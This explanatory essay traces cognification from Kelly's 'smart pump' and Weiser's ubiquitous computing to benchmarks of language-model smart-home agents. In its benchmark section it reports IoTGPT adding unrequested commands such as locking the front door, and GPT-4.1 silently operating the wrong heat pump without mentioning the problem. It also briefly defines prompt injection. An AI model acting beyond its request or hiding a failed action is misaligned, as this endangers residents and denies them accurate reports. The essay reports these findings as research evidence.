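# Cognification: putting intelligence into ordinary objects, and whether it does good or harm

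## What cognification means and where the idea came from

Cognification is the addition of artificial intelligence (AI) to objects, processes and infrastructure that already worked without it. The word comes from Kevin Kelly, an American technology writer who co-founded the magazine *Wired* in 1993. He usually illustrates the idea with a water pump. Electricity turned the farmer's hand pump into an electric pump, and Kelly said in his 2016 TED talk, *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*, that adding AI turns it into a smart pump.

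Kelly did not explain how the smart pump would work, but it could work like this. A sensor reads the water level in the tank. A program uses that reading, the weather forecast, the price of electricity and last week's use to decide whether to switch the motor on or off. Then the sensor reads the level again. Engineers call this repeated cycle of measuring, deciding and acting a control loop. An old-fashioned float switch also runs a control loop, but it follows one fixed rule, starting the motor when the water falls below a set mark. In the smart pump, a program, often one that has learned from data, makes a judgement that the farmer used to make or that nobody made.

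Kelly uses the term broadly. His examples in the talk include the pocket calculator, satellite navigation, Netflix's recommendations and the autopilot, which by his account flies an airliner for all but seven or eight minutes. By that usage, much of the world was already cognified in 2016, so it helps to ask what kind of smartness a speaker means by "smart". A heating system might follow a timetable, learn when the family comes home, or be controlled by a language-model agent (a program trained on large amounts of text that carries out requests by choosing and issuing commands to software or devices). All three count as cognified, but they fail in quite different ways.

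### A utility like electricity

Kelly made the case in an October 2014 Wired article, *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World*. He made it again in the TED talk and in his book *The Inevitable* (2016), whose second chapter is titled "Cognifying".

He says the Industrial Revolution rested on "artificial power". Before it, people made everything with human or animal muscle. Steam and fossil fuels replaced muscle, and then the grid carried the new power to every home, factory and farm, where anybody could buy it by plugging something in. People who could never have built a generator could use it to improve a tool they already understood. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because most industries use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions.

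Kelly expects AI to spread the same way, with companies running models on their own distant servers and selling the answers over the internet. This is called cloud inference. (The alternative, on-device inference, runs the model inside the object.) Kelly told his audience that they could already buy AI from Google at six cents for a hundred requests, so a founder doesn't need to invent any. The formula for the next 10,000 start-ups, he said, is to "take x and add AI". In his account, a 250-horsepower car also gets 250 minds, and a million smart pumps and similar objects add up to a second industrial revolution.

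Kelly (2016), in *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs*, an excerpt from the book, gave three reasons why cognification is happening now. The first was cheap hardware. Video games had created a mass market for graphics chips, which do many calculations at once, and in 2009 Andrew Ng and a team at Stanford realised that these chips could run neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern AI. Ordinary processors took several weeks to work through a network with 100 million adjustable numbers, while a cluster of graphics chips took a day. The second reason was that the internet had accumulated the examples these networks learn from. The third was that Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers had found better ways to train networks with many layers.

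In *How to Use Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post condensing his Wired article, Kelly predicted that customers would buy as much IQ as they needed, on demand, from only two or three big companies. His reason was network effects. The more people use a service, the more it has to learn from, the better it becomes, and the more people it attracts. So the use of intelligence would spread everywhere, but very few companies would supply it. Kelly passes over this quickly and seems untroubled by it, though a reader wary of large companies might see grounds for an objection.

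Kelly's forecast rests on a broader claim that the general direction of technology is inevitable but the particulars are not. Nobody can predict the path of a raindrop falling into a valley, he said, but every raindrop goes down. In the same way, telephones and the internet were inevitable, but the iPhone and Twitter were not. He considered making things smarter one of these inevitable trends, and concluded that people can steer the particulars only if they embrace the trend.

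It is hard to separate the particulars from the trend. If every smart pump ends up sending its readings to the manufacturer, Kelly's image gives no way to tell whether that was inevitable, like the slope of the valley, or only one possible outcome, like the path of a single raindrop. A good deal of the disagreement about cognification is over details like this. Someone can accept the overall trend Kelly describes and still think it matters enormously who holds the data and who can switch the pump off.

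Early readers of the Wired article disagreed on a related question. Wladawsky-Berger (2014) asked on his technology blog whether the new machines were simply the next tools after electricity, cars and computers, or something radically different because they embody intelligence. He agreed with Kelly that they were tools. *Our machine masters* (2014), a New York Times column, was more uneasy. The columnist was glad that a music service could find songs to his taste, but a little nervous that it might end up determining that taste. Ordinary tools raise this worry less, if at all, because they don't recommend anything to their users.

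### Computers that disappear

The plan to put computing into everything is more than two decades older than Kelly's word for it. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at the research laboratory PARC in California, used the term "ubiquitous computing" for his version, in which people no longer notice the many computers spread through their surroundings. Weiser (1991) wrote in *The Computer for the 21st Century* that the most profound technologies are the ones that disappear. He gave writing as an example, since people absorb a street sign without any sense of sitting down to read.

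Weiser's mechanical example was the electric motor. At the turn of the twentieth century, a typical factory had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Small, cheap motors made it possible to give each machine its own, and later to put many motors into one machine. Weiser went through the shop manual of an ordinary car and found twenty-two motors and twenty-five solenoids (coils that push or pull a metal rod), all of which worked without the driver thinking about them. He expected computers to spread in the same way, with hundreds in a room.

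Weiser and his colleagues had already built some of it. They had prototypes in three sizes, with tabs roughly as big as a sticky note, pads as big as a sheet of paper and boards as big as a blackboard. Staff wore badges that reported their position to receivers around the building. Doors opened only to the right badge, and the system forwarded telephone calls to whichever room a person was in. It also filled in diaries automatically, on the assumption that several people in one room were probably holding a meeting and that the file on the screen was probably its subject. Weiser insisted that none of this required a revolution in artificial intelligence. A computer can adapt its behaviour usefully with only a record of which room it is in. In the imagined day near the end of the article, a woman called Sal has an alarm clock that asks "coffee?" when it detects her stirring, and it can recognise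 only the words "yes" and "no".

In the same article, Weiser warned that hundreds of linked computers in every room, all able to sense the people near them, could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy". One rogue tab could record everything that happened in a room, and bosses, officials and marketing firms could make unpleasant use of the badge data. He was still fairly confident of the remedies. Cryptography could keep private data private if engineers designed it in from the outset. He also liked a rule proposed by Jim Morris of Carnegie Mellon University, that computers should have the same safeguards as the physical world, where a burglar can force a lock but leaves evidence. Both remedies work best against an intruder and do much less about a company that runs the system and receives the data by design.

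The pump helps distinguish cognification from related terms. In ubiquitous computing, the pump contains a processor, simple or sophisticated, that the farmer never thinks about. In the Internet of Things, everyday objects carry sensors or switches and exchange data over a network, so a pump that sends its water level to the farmer's phone qualifies even if the farmer still makes every decision. Ambient intelligence, the name of a European research programme from about 1999, means surroundings that recognise who is present and respond to them. Cognification means that the pump itself makes judgements. One product can be all of these things, but it need not be. A camera that identifies birds on its own chip, without a network connection, is cognified but is not part of the Internet of Things. The distinction matters for risk because a network connection gives attackers a way in, while delegating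 judgement allows bad decisions, and an object may have either problem without the other.

### Four stories about 2010

The idea of ambient intelligence began in European policy making. Burgelman, who helped write the scenarios described below, later recalled that European policy makers wanted an independent vision that went beyond the talk of infrastructure coming mainly from the United States. The European Commission's advisory group on information technology, ISTAG, published a vision statement in 1999. In May 2000 it commissioned stories about how ordinary people might live with the technology in 2010. About 35 experts took part, and *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) presents the results.

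Maria is a businesswoman who lands in a Far Eastern country with hand luggage and a communicator on her wrist. It handles the identity checks while she walks through immigration without stopping. Her hired car opens as she approaches, the hotel room adjusts its temperature, lighting and music to her preferences, and after a rough sales meeting her heart monitor advises rest. (She has a gin and tonic.)

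Dimitrios, a 32-year-old who works for a food company, wears a "Digital Me" that answers his calls in a copy of his voice. While he has coffee with his boss, it talks briefly with his wife and tries to put her off, until it classes her call as urgent and rings him. At the same time, it handles a request from an elderly stranger who has left home without his heart medicine. Dimitrios takes the same drugs, so the device has data on them. It decides, without asking Dimitrios, to send a list of nearby pharmacies and not to reveal his name or offer his help.

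The other two stories concern whole communities. In one, Carmen asks for a lift to work and the system finds a driver going her way. Her fridge displays a cake recipe and marks the missing milk and eggs. When pollution crosses a threshold, a city-wide system lowers the maximum speed of every motor vehicle. In the other, Annette and Solomon belong to an environmental study group, with members aged 10 to 75, which meets in a room whose system runs the timetable. The system greets Annette, has last night's homework ready and suggests what she might work on. Solomon is new, so it asks his permission to fetch his background from a similar system that already has his records. The compilers thought Maria's world would be the easiest to achieve and Annette and Solomon's probably the hardest.

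Ducatel and colleagues called these plausible futures, not predictions, and they included some awkward details. Maria's quick drive downtown depends on priority access that locals had resented as a favour to affluent foreigners. Dimitrios meant to keep his device's information about him up to date but never got round to it. They also set conditions for public acceptance. The most concrete was that the "off-switch" should be within reach, because the technology could easily take on an aspect of "them controlling us". They admitted that the business case was not yet self-evident. They suggested, among other models, a free service funded by advertisers paying for the customer's attention, which seems a poor fit for a device that answers the telephone in its owner's voice.

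### The same world when it fails

A few years later, *Personal data protection vital to future civil liberties*, from the Commission's research news service, CORDIS, reported that hundreds of millions of euros had already been spent on ambient intelligence research. The Commission also funded a project to imagine how the technology could go wrong. SWAMI (Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence) brought together five research institutions and ran for 18 months from February 2005. In *Dark scenarios*, part of the book that followed, Ahonen and colleagues (2008) told four stories of their own. They had reviewed existing scenarios and often found drawbacks that had received little attention. For each new story, they checked whether the technology was probable and whether the press had reported anything similar.

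In the first, blackmailers lock a man named Paul out of his home's security system. Meanwhile, his teenage son gets into his study, where a folded carpet has kept the door from closing, and fools the computer's eye scanner with a printed picture of Paul's iris. Paul's wife, Maruja, walks through a park in a borrowed blouse. A gang reads the radio tag in the fabric, breaks into the shop's customer records, and finds that the buyer is a well-off woman who lives alone. Assuming the buyer is the woman in the park, the gang goes to burgle her flat, but she is at home, and one of them punches her in the face.

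The second story is the grimmest. A child hacks into the traffic management system in Florence, the lights at a big junction turn green in all directions, and a coach carrying 46 elderly tourists crashes. Some passengers wear health monitors that are incompatible with the Italian system, so the rescue centre counts only 32 people and sends too few ambulances. One 84-year-old woman has an outdated monitor because her insurer would not pay for a new one. She is missing from the paramedics' automatic list of the badly hurt, and when she tells them she is only exhausted, they leave her on a bench. The paramedics depend so heavily on the devices that they can no longer make a simple diagnosis. She dies of internal bleeding before she reaches hospital.

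The third takes place at a company that compiles detailed files on almost everyone in the rich countries. Three employees copy the files and vanish, and the company tells nobody for weeks. The fourth is an imaginary breakfast television show. One guest, a politician, now switches off his sensors in public. He misses emergency announcements as a result, can't get into the frequent-flyer lounge, and learns that companies keep a profile of "the anonymous" as a group. The show then reports that a virus made the city's traffic lights change at random every five seconds for almost an hour. It also reports that organisers abandoned a concert and sent almost 50,000 people home because the crowd-control system and the crowd had misread each other.

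CORDIS's *The potential dangers of Ambient Intelligence* sorted SWAMI's concerns under five headings. Privacy suffers when a room holds facts about people before they enter it. Identity may shrink to a digital record that is less flexible than the person, as when Paul loses a promotion because of a faulty police profile. Security gets harder as signals pass between many networks and suppliers, and trust concerns how far anyone can rely on the whole arrangement. The last heading, the digital divide, covers exclusion, and the woman on the bench is the extreme case.

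The SWAMI team's argument about privacy goes deeper than any of the stories. They held that ambient intelligence requires constantly registering people's presence and behaviour, so it involves surveillance even if nobody abuses it. That seems right as far as it goes, since a room cannot greet Annette by name without identifying her. But nobody has to store the record, send it out of the building or sell it, and designers and lawmakers have some choice about those further steps.

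Stories are weak evidence, because a writer can make any gadget turn out well or badly, and neither set of scenarios shows how often its events would happen. They are most useful side by side, because much of the equipment is the same. Carmen's city slows its traffic by remote command, and in SWAMI's Florence a child controls a similar system. The device that holds off Dimitrios's wife during his coffee break resembles one in Florence that stops a frightened daughter from reaching her parents after the crash. *Dark scenarios* cites the Dimitrios story as the model. The difference between the good day and the bad one more often comes from incompatible versions, skipped updates, an insurer's budget, or who else could get into the system than from the invention itself.

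### What existed when 2010 arrived

Punie (2003) noted that most of the technology the vision required was still in laboratories and not on the market. In 2010, the year in which Maria was supposed to land, José, Rodrigues and Otero looked back over a decade of their own field in *Ambient Intelligence* and reported a persistent gap between its promises and its achievements. Two features central to the vision, anticipating what people want and adapting closely to each person, were still far from achieved, and researchers had begun to doubt whether they were worth achieving. Much of the effort still went into building systems from scratch to act out the official scenarios, rather than extending earlier work.

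They gave several reasons. Everyday life is hard to model, and the systems had to draw very complex inferences from sparse, imperfect data. The systems were also hard to install, because each relied on detailed knowledge of its setting that the developers carried in their heads, often without realising it. Moving a "smart" meeting room to another building meant bringing the experts back to start again. The scenarios had also misled researchers, who treated ambient intelligence as something close to a specification, although ISTAG had asked readers to treat it as an imagined concept. José and colleagues suggested less ambitious, or at least different, goals. For example, a good smart coffee machine might help people find out why today's coffee is worse than usual, and leave them to decide when they want a cup.

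This essay gives insiders' views rather than a count of products, and its verdict covers only rooms that anticipate their occupants' needs. Gadgets in general were doing well. The essay notes that energy meters, cameras and digital photo frames were entering homes one at a time, each tied to its own online service, and considers this the more promising route. It suggests that the real value of an energy meter might appear once the household handed the analysis of its consumption to an outside service. That idea is very close to Kelly's smart pump and came four years before the Wired article. It also means that an outside company runs the system instead of the household.

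Language models can now make sense of a loosely worded request, so the complaint about inference is much weaker than it was. The obstacles of installation and upkeep remain, as does the question of whether anyone wanted such objects in the first place.

### The claims to test

Optimists expect intelligence to become cheap, to be useful inside objects, and to reach nearly everyone. We can check the first claim against prices. Usefulness should show up as energy saved, injuries avoided or work done faster, though the timing of measured gains may be misleading. Economists describe a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first understates and later overstates the gains from a general-purpose technology. A disappointing decade would therefore not by itself refute Kelly. His claim that intelligence will reach nearly everyone is the weakest of the three on his own premises, because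 he expects two or three companies to own the supply.

People who hold the dark view expect companies and governments to watch people through the objects they buy, and expect those objects to serve somebody other than the owner. The danger that an object will serve somebody else is greatest with a tethered product, one that depends on its maker's servers, software or permission after the sale. They also expect failures that nobody notices in time. Many devices may go wrong at once because they share a part, a model, a network or a signal. Engineers call this a correlated failure, and the traffic lights on SWAMI's breakfast show are an example. An attacker may also plant text in what a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

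The remaining fear is that people will stop exercising their own judgement, as the paramedics in Florence had. This affects human oversight, a person's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. An off-switch within reach lets a farmer stop a pump, but it is little help if the farmer doesn't know that the pump has misread the tank.

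## How a device senses, decides and acts

A home heating controller regulates temperature much as a float switch regulates water level. Its sensor is usually a thermistor, a bead whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. A small circuit converts the resistance into a number, and a chip compares that number with the chosen temperature. If the room is too cold, the chip closes a relay (an electrical switch), which starts the boiler, and the radiators warm the room. A minute later the chip reads the sensor again, and the new reading reflects the heat added so far. Engineers use the word "feedback" for this process, in which the result of one decision becomes an input to the next.

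Feedback lets a simple device cope with events its designer didn't plan for. A thermostat can't identify an open window or the arrival of twelve dinner guests, but it responds to the change in air temperature that each causes. However, it measures the temperature at only one point. If an installer puts it in the afternoon sun, it may read 24 degrees while the back bedroom is at 16. It will then keep the boiler off and show no sign of a fault.

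### From a fixed rule to "I'm cold"

The simplest way to decide is a fixed rule. With the dial at 20 degrees, the controller might start the boiler below 19.5 and stop it above 20.5. The gap between the thresholds keeps the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds. Anyone can read this rule and check it with a thermometer, and it doesn't change over time. But the boiler doesn't start until the room is already cold, and the radiators keep giving out heat after it stops, so the room gets warmer than intended.

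A small model trained on past data can help a device act in advance. Suppose a family wants 20 degrees at seven in the morning and the room falls to 16 overnight. On a mild night the heating raises the temperature by 2 degrees an hour, so the boiler has to start at five. On a frosty night it manages only 1 degree an hour, so the boiler has to start at three. A trained model uses the indoor and outdoor temperatures to predict how long the warm-up will take. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its predictions fit the logged warm-ups as closely as possible. Similar methods can predict when people will be home. *PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier home systems that learned to detect falls by elderly people, predict residents' next activity and reduce power consumption.

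Learning from the log introduces new errors. A trained model works well as long as conditions in the house resemble those in the log, but a new baby, a night job or a replacement boiler can change them suddenly. The model may also learn the wrong pattern. If a family turned the heating down for three weeks while on holiday, the data look much like those of a family that likes a cold house. These errors are also harder to trace, because a technician who finds the boiler running at three in the morning can't look up the rule that started it.

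Neither version can act on the words "I'm cold", which name no room, device or temperature, but a language-model agent can. Software turns the speech into text and attaches a description of the home. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) prints an example prompt in which this description lists the devices in each room with their current settings and permitted ranges, such as a bedroom light at 65 on a scale of 0 to 100. The prompt restricts the model to commands those devices accept and gives it an error code for requests the home can't meet. The model might then write a command that sets the living-room thermostat to 22 degrees, which ordinary software passes on. The thermostat's fixed rule still controls the boiler, within the thermostat's own limits.

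Some requests involve several devices. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, built IoTGPT, an agent that handles such requests in three stages. Given "make the bedroom ready for sleep", it first proposes subtasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner and dimming a lamp. It then writes the commands for each subtask with the values left blank, and finally fills them in from a record of the household's preferences. It stores each subtask, so a later request to keep the kitchen cool can reuse the air-conditioning commands with fewer calls to the language model. The user can review and change the whole plan before anything runs.

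### Valid commands that nobody wanted

An agent accepts wording that no programmer foresaw and can combine devices that nobody had connected before, but it also makes mistakes that thermostats don't. Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, gave three small language models an imaginary home with only four devices: a living-room light, a living-room thermostat, a balcony light and a front-door lock. When asked to set the balcony light to 150%, the smallest model put 150 into the command. When a request was for the air conditioner in a bedroom that had none, the largest model invented one, and the other two changed the living-room thermostat. "Turn off the light" could have meant either light, but all three models turned off the one in the living room. Given "good night, secure the front door", the largest model wrote a command to unlock the door and then another to lock it.

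Ordinary software can catch some of these errors, such as a brightness of 150 or a device that isn't on the list. But it can't catch a permitted command that the user didn't mean, which in a house may leave an oven on or a door open.

In Masood and her colleagues' own system, Trail, the model chooses a room from a list, then a device in that room, then an operation on that device, instead of writing the command freely. The model assigns a probability to each option, and Trail multiplies the probabilities of the three chosen options and refuses the request if the product is below 0.27. Three choices at 0.9 give about 0.73, so the command goes ahead, but three at 0.6 give about 0.22, so Trail refuses. In tests where the home description lacked the necessary information, Trail correctly refused 88.5% of the time. An ordinary language model of the same size, also trained on smart-home requests,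 did so 24.5% of the time.

Trail still made one error in the four-device home. The living room was at 21 degrees, the user asked to "make it a bit warmer", and Trail set the thermostat to 26. That is a valid temperature for a valid device in the right room. (Two of the three small models had chosen 22, the answer the researchers had in mind.)

The meaning of "warmer" also depends on who is speaking. Shan and colleagues generated 1,780 dialogues in which commands get shorter over time, as they do between people who know each other well. A command that first names a room, a device and a temperature later becomes a request to take care of the air conditioner tonight. In some of the simulated households, three people prefer different temperatures. Accuracy fell substantially in all ten models tested, and giving them access to earlier conversations did not fully restore it. GPT-4o, one of the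 ten, wrote the commands, and real people may rarely be so vague. The drop is therefore better evidence that models struggle with vague commands than that such commands are common.

### Where the model runs

Whether a model can live inside the controller depends first on memory:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A warm-up model with 250,000 parameters at 8 bits each needs 250 kB. That can fit on a microcontroller, the cheap single-chip computer in most appliances, which typically has between a few hundred kilobytes and a few megabytes of memory. A small language model with 3 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, needs 1.5 GB, which is 6,000 times as much and more than any ordinary microcontroller can hold. Both models also need some working memory.

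Speed is the next obstacle. A language model produces its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and for each token the processor has to read practically all the parameters from memory. If the memory delivers 30 GB a second and the model occupies 1.5 GB, the processor can get through the model 20 times a second. The limit is therefore about 20 tokens a second, however fast the chip can calculate. (Some designs use only part of the model for each token, which raises the limit.)

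*MiCU* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi uses in its smart-home app. Its answers average 52 tokens, which would take 2.6 seconds at 20 tokens a second. That may be tolerable for a device command, but a model that first writes out 600 tokens of reasoning would need half a minute, probably longer than the user would take to adjust the device by hand. Trail saves time because it chooses from a list instead of writing an answer. It makes about five choices per request, and its median delay was 0.17 seconds, roughly a third of that of the comparable model that writes its commands out. However, Trail ran on a workstation graphics card, so "local" here means on a fairly powerful computer in the house, with the thermostat as its client.

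A company's server has much faster memory, and it can read the parameters once to handle many customers' requests at the same time. The distance to the server need not add much delay. Han and colleagues report that MiCU's servers respond in 173 milliseconds on average, about the same as Trail in the home. The long waits come from agents that call a large model repeatedly. Yu and colleagues tested an older research agent, SAGE, which makes a new plan for each request and calls the language model at every step. It took up to 151 seconds on some instructions.

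The cost of a command also varies widely. MiCU handles about 1.7 million page views a day on four consumer graphics cards, so its cost per command must be very low. A single instruction to SAGE, to save energy if nobody was home, once cost $4.20, which could easily be more than the energy saved was worth. With on-device inference, the buyer pays for a better chip at the start and for electricity afterwards. With cloud inference, somebody has to keep paying for servers as long as the product is in use, which for a thermostat may be fifteen years.

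Running the model in the home is better for privacy than running it in the cloud. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*, point out that a typical cloud assistant sends out the spoken command with a description of the home and often a profile of the user, all under an account with a name and an email address. Anyone who keeps these records can work out when people cook, exercise and sleep. A local model can keep all this information in the home, and it continues to work when the internet connection fails. With a cloud agent, residents can't turn up the heating during an outage unless the thermostat has a dial.

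Small local models produce worse results. Huang and colleagues gave the same loosely worded command to GPT-4 in the cloud and to LLaMA3, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a local server. GPT-4 found a full set of relevant devices, while LLaMA3 mentioned only the lights and the music player. Further training on data made using the large model narrowed the gap but did not close it. Agent designs can also fail when moved to a small model. In the tests in *AdaHome* (2026), SAGE running on a small model could keep looking up what the devices could do without ever issuing a command.

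Huang and colleagues propose a compromise in which the assistant runs at home and consults a cloud model only when the user is dissatisfied and agrees to it. The assistant disguises the command before sending it. The arithmetic suggests that the work could be divided further. The fixed rule and the warm-up model can run on the thermostat, since they need almost no computing resources and no network, and the language model can run wherever there is enough capacity. If a family's connection failed, the heating would then keep working without the language model.

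### What is on sale

A buyer can't tell from the word "AI" on a box whether a device uses fixed rules or learned control. A washing machine that weighs the load and looks up the water level in a table runs a fixed rule if engineers filled in the table by hand. It uses learned control if the manufacturer trained a model on recorded washes, or if the machine adjusts itself using data from its owner's washes. The difference depends on what data, if any, the behaviour came from. The Nest Learning Thermostat, on sale since 2011, uses learned control because it builds its timetable from the temperatures its owners choose. Much of what people call a smart home runs on fixed rules. Yu and colleagues note that Samsung SmartThings, Google Home and Apple HomeKit let users put together trigger rules on a screen. A rule that turns on a light when someone enters the living room is as fixed as a float switch,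 though it has a better interface.

Voice control long relied on similar methods. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant did well on requests that matched patterns their makers had prepared. When Huang and colleagues told Siri that a party was beginning and asked it to let all the guests in, it returned web search results. The makers have since turned to language models. Amazon began offering a version called Alexa+ in 2025, and later that year Google started replacing Google Assistant on its home speakers with Gemini for Home.

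Xiaomi has published the most detailed account of such a change in a working product. By September 2025 its platform connected more than a billion devices and had 114.6 million monthly users. Before MiCU, the Xiaomi Home app's command system used hand-written rules to match the names of devices, properties and rooms. It could fail when a user asked to set a desk lamp to "Bright mode", because the lamp has no such mode and the user only wanted more light. Han and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 50,000 examples, partly drawn from user logs, and all commands now go through it. The added intelligence is all on the company's servers, and the lamps are unchanged.

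A general language model would not have improved much on the old rules. On Xiaomi's test set of about 9,000 commands from real logs, the rules got 66.3% right, the smaller GPT-4o-mini 63.8%, GPT-4o 73.6%, and MiCU 94.6%. Specialization in this range of products seems to have mattered more than model size, although the general models in that comparison are now old.

The company also ran a week-long live test, with half the traffic going to each system. Users corrected 4.16% of the actions chosen by the rules and 2.59% of those chosen by MiCU. Expert reviewers examined 570 of the more complex sessions for each system and judged 47.1% of the rules' actions correct, compared with 78.3% of MiCU's. Both measures favour the language model, but they imply very different failure rates, partly because most everyday commands are easy. Some people probably also walk over to the switch instead of correcting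 a wrong lamp in the app.

### How well home agents carry out requests

Few companies publish figures like these, so most of the evidence comes from simulated homes. For *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) created 100 virtual homes, each with at least 47 devices, and more than 170,000 instructions. Some instructions are impossible to carry out, for example because the home doesn't have the device, and the correct answer is then an error code. An instruction with several parts counts as a success only if every part is right.

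GPT-4o carried out 46.7% of the valid single commands and correctly rejected 79.1% of the impossible ones. It succeeded on 13.9% of the sentences that contained several valid commands, and on none of those in which all of several commands were impossible. When the prompt included four worked examples, success rose to 74.3% on single commands and to 61.9% on the all-impossible sentences. Gains that large suggest that many of the earlier failures came from the answer format the test required. With examples, o3-mini had the best overall result, 74.4%. A tired person might well mix possible and impossible commands in one sentence, and even o3-mini succeeded on only 38.5% of such sentences.

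Li and colleagues compared commands with a list of correct answers, and the temperature in their test homes never changed. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which commands change the conditions in the home. It follows Matter, the industry standard for communication between smart-home devices, and recalculates temperature, humidity, light and air quality every tenth of a second. An agent has to look up what is in the room, send commands and deal with their effects. The researchers tested 18 models on 600 episodes, half of them with requests that could not be fulfilled. The table shows two models' success rates and average times on the requests that could be fulfilled.

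| Request | GPT-4.1 | Time | GPT-5.1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the home ("How humid is the kitchen?") | 98% | 8 s | 100% | 36 s |
| Indirect complaint ("It feels too sticky") | 44% | 24 s | 80% | 109 s |
| Named device and setting | 84% | 23 s | 86% | 79 s |
| Action at a set time | 50% | 27 s | 60% | 121 s |
| Action when another device finishes | 46% | 29 s | 72% | 135 s |
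| Two devices finishing together | 34% | 30 s | 56% | 113 s |

GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before answering, did far better on complaints such as "It feels too sticky" and "I'm cold", but it took nearly two minutes to respond. GPT-4.1's score of 44% is a little unfair, because it often dimmed or brightened lights gradually and the simulator checked them too soon. When the simulator waited three seconds before checking, the score rose to 62%. GPT-4.1's failures on impossible requests are more worrying. When a user asked it to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that did not exist, it ran the one in the living room and did not mention the problem.

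Requests about the future were hardest, partly because the control loop lacks feedback when a scheduled action fails. When an agent sends a command that a device can't accept, it receives an error message and can try again. In the four models the researchers checked for this, more than 40% of the successes with named devices included at least one such recovery. With a scheduled action, the simulator confirms only that it has stored the plan, as real platforms do, and sends no message if the plan later fails. Seo and colleagues tried prompting the agent to check its own schedule before and after it ran. This rescued at most 18.5% of the failures where one device had to wait for another, and none where two had to finish together. When the system reported each failure directly, the agent recovered in 55% to 67% of cases. So a good part of the weakness comes from missing feedback, and fixing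 that depends as much on engineering as on better models.

Newer models score higher, but the same kinds of task are still the hardest. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,100 tasks from researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, covers homes with up to 135 devices. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, 85.2%. It succeeded on 94% of simple commands but only 64% of requests for lasting rules, such as turning on the hallway lights whenever a sensor detects movement. At 94%, a household that makes twenty simple requests a day would see about one mistake a day. That error rate would be unacceptable for a door lock. Success on these tasks is also no evidence that a model would notice a dangerous device.

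Agents can also do too much. Yu and colleagues tested IoTGPT on 97 tasks in a virtual home with 26 devices, with the user's review of the plan switched off. It completed up to 83.5% of the tasks the first time it encountered them, depending on the language model it used. An older agent called Sasha completed 49.5% with GPT-4o. But in 8% to 22% of tasks, IoTGPT issued commands that were not in the reference answer. Told to save energy if nobody was home, it turned off the appliances and also locked the door. Yu and colleagues regard many of these extra commands as potentially useful, and some users would agree, but locking the door could shut out someone who had gone into the garden without a key. More capable models issued more extra commands, so in this test they increased the need for someone to review the plan first.

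IoTGPT did better still once its memory was filled, and with GPT-4o it was about a third faster. The second round repeated the same tasks in different words, so the gain applies to a household's routines and may not carry over to new requests. In a small study with 15 people, SAGE also got faster as the tasks got harder, because it misread requests for lasting rules as orders to act at once, which take less work.

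All these tests assume that software can do the job alone. Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, asked people what they would request from a robot that could move around the home, handle objects and control smart devices. Of 1,443 usable requests, commands to devices could complete only 39.6%. The rest needed the robot's own senses or hands, since no command will put a shirt into a washing machine. (People who have just been told to imagine a robot with hands will naturally think of work for them, so the share may be too low.)

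The researchers then built 40 of the requests into a simulator where a robot could press an appliance's buttons or send it commands over the network. They tested each of two robot-control models alone, with a planning model, and with a planning model that could also send commands. No setup completed any of the 120 test episodes. Even when the researchers supplied a perfect plan and correct device commands, more than 90% of the failed attempts stopped at moving around, picking something up or handling a door. The robots had learned from only 340 human demonstrations, which probably made them clumsier. But when the researchers replaced the robot's body with one that never failed, the best planner, GPT-6 Luna, still got through only 57.3% of its plan on average before missing a step.

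## Why intelligence is compared with electricity, and what follows for productivity

Kelly bases his hopeful forecast on the economic history of electricity. It became a utility, factories connected to it, and output per worker rose. The records of American factories support this account, but they also suggest that the advice to "take x and add AI" is too simple. Owners who added an electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged seem to have gained little. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their factories around what motors could do.

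### From one motor in the basement to one on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explained the drawbacks of the single-engine factory that Weiser described. Leather belts ran from shafts hung from the ceiling down to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. All the shafting turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and turning it took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. When the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room stopped, and sometimes the whole factory.

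Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, and in the early years they replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The motor let the owners use water power from a dam upriver, but the looms stayed in the same places and the work did not change.

During the 1890s some factory owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could stop one department while another worked late, and put up buildings that no single shaft could have served. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with workshops in six separate wings.

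The last step was "unit drive", with a motor on every machine and no shafts. It usually cost a little more to install, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as before. But owners could now arrange the machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been, and daylight could come through the roof. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it used several times as much power as the shafts.

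This took decades. By Devine's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old shafts with electric motors in 1962.

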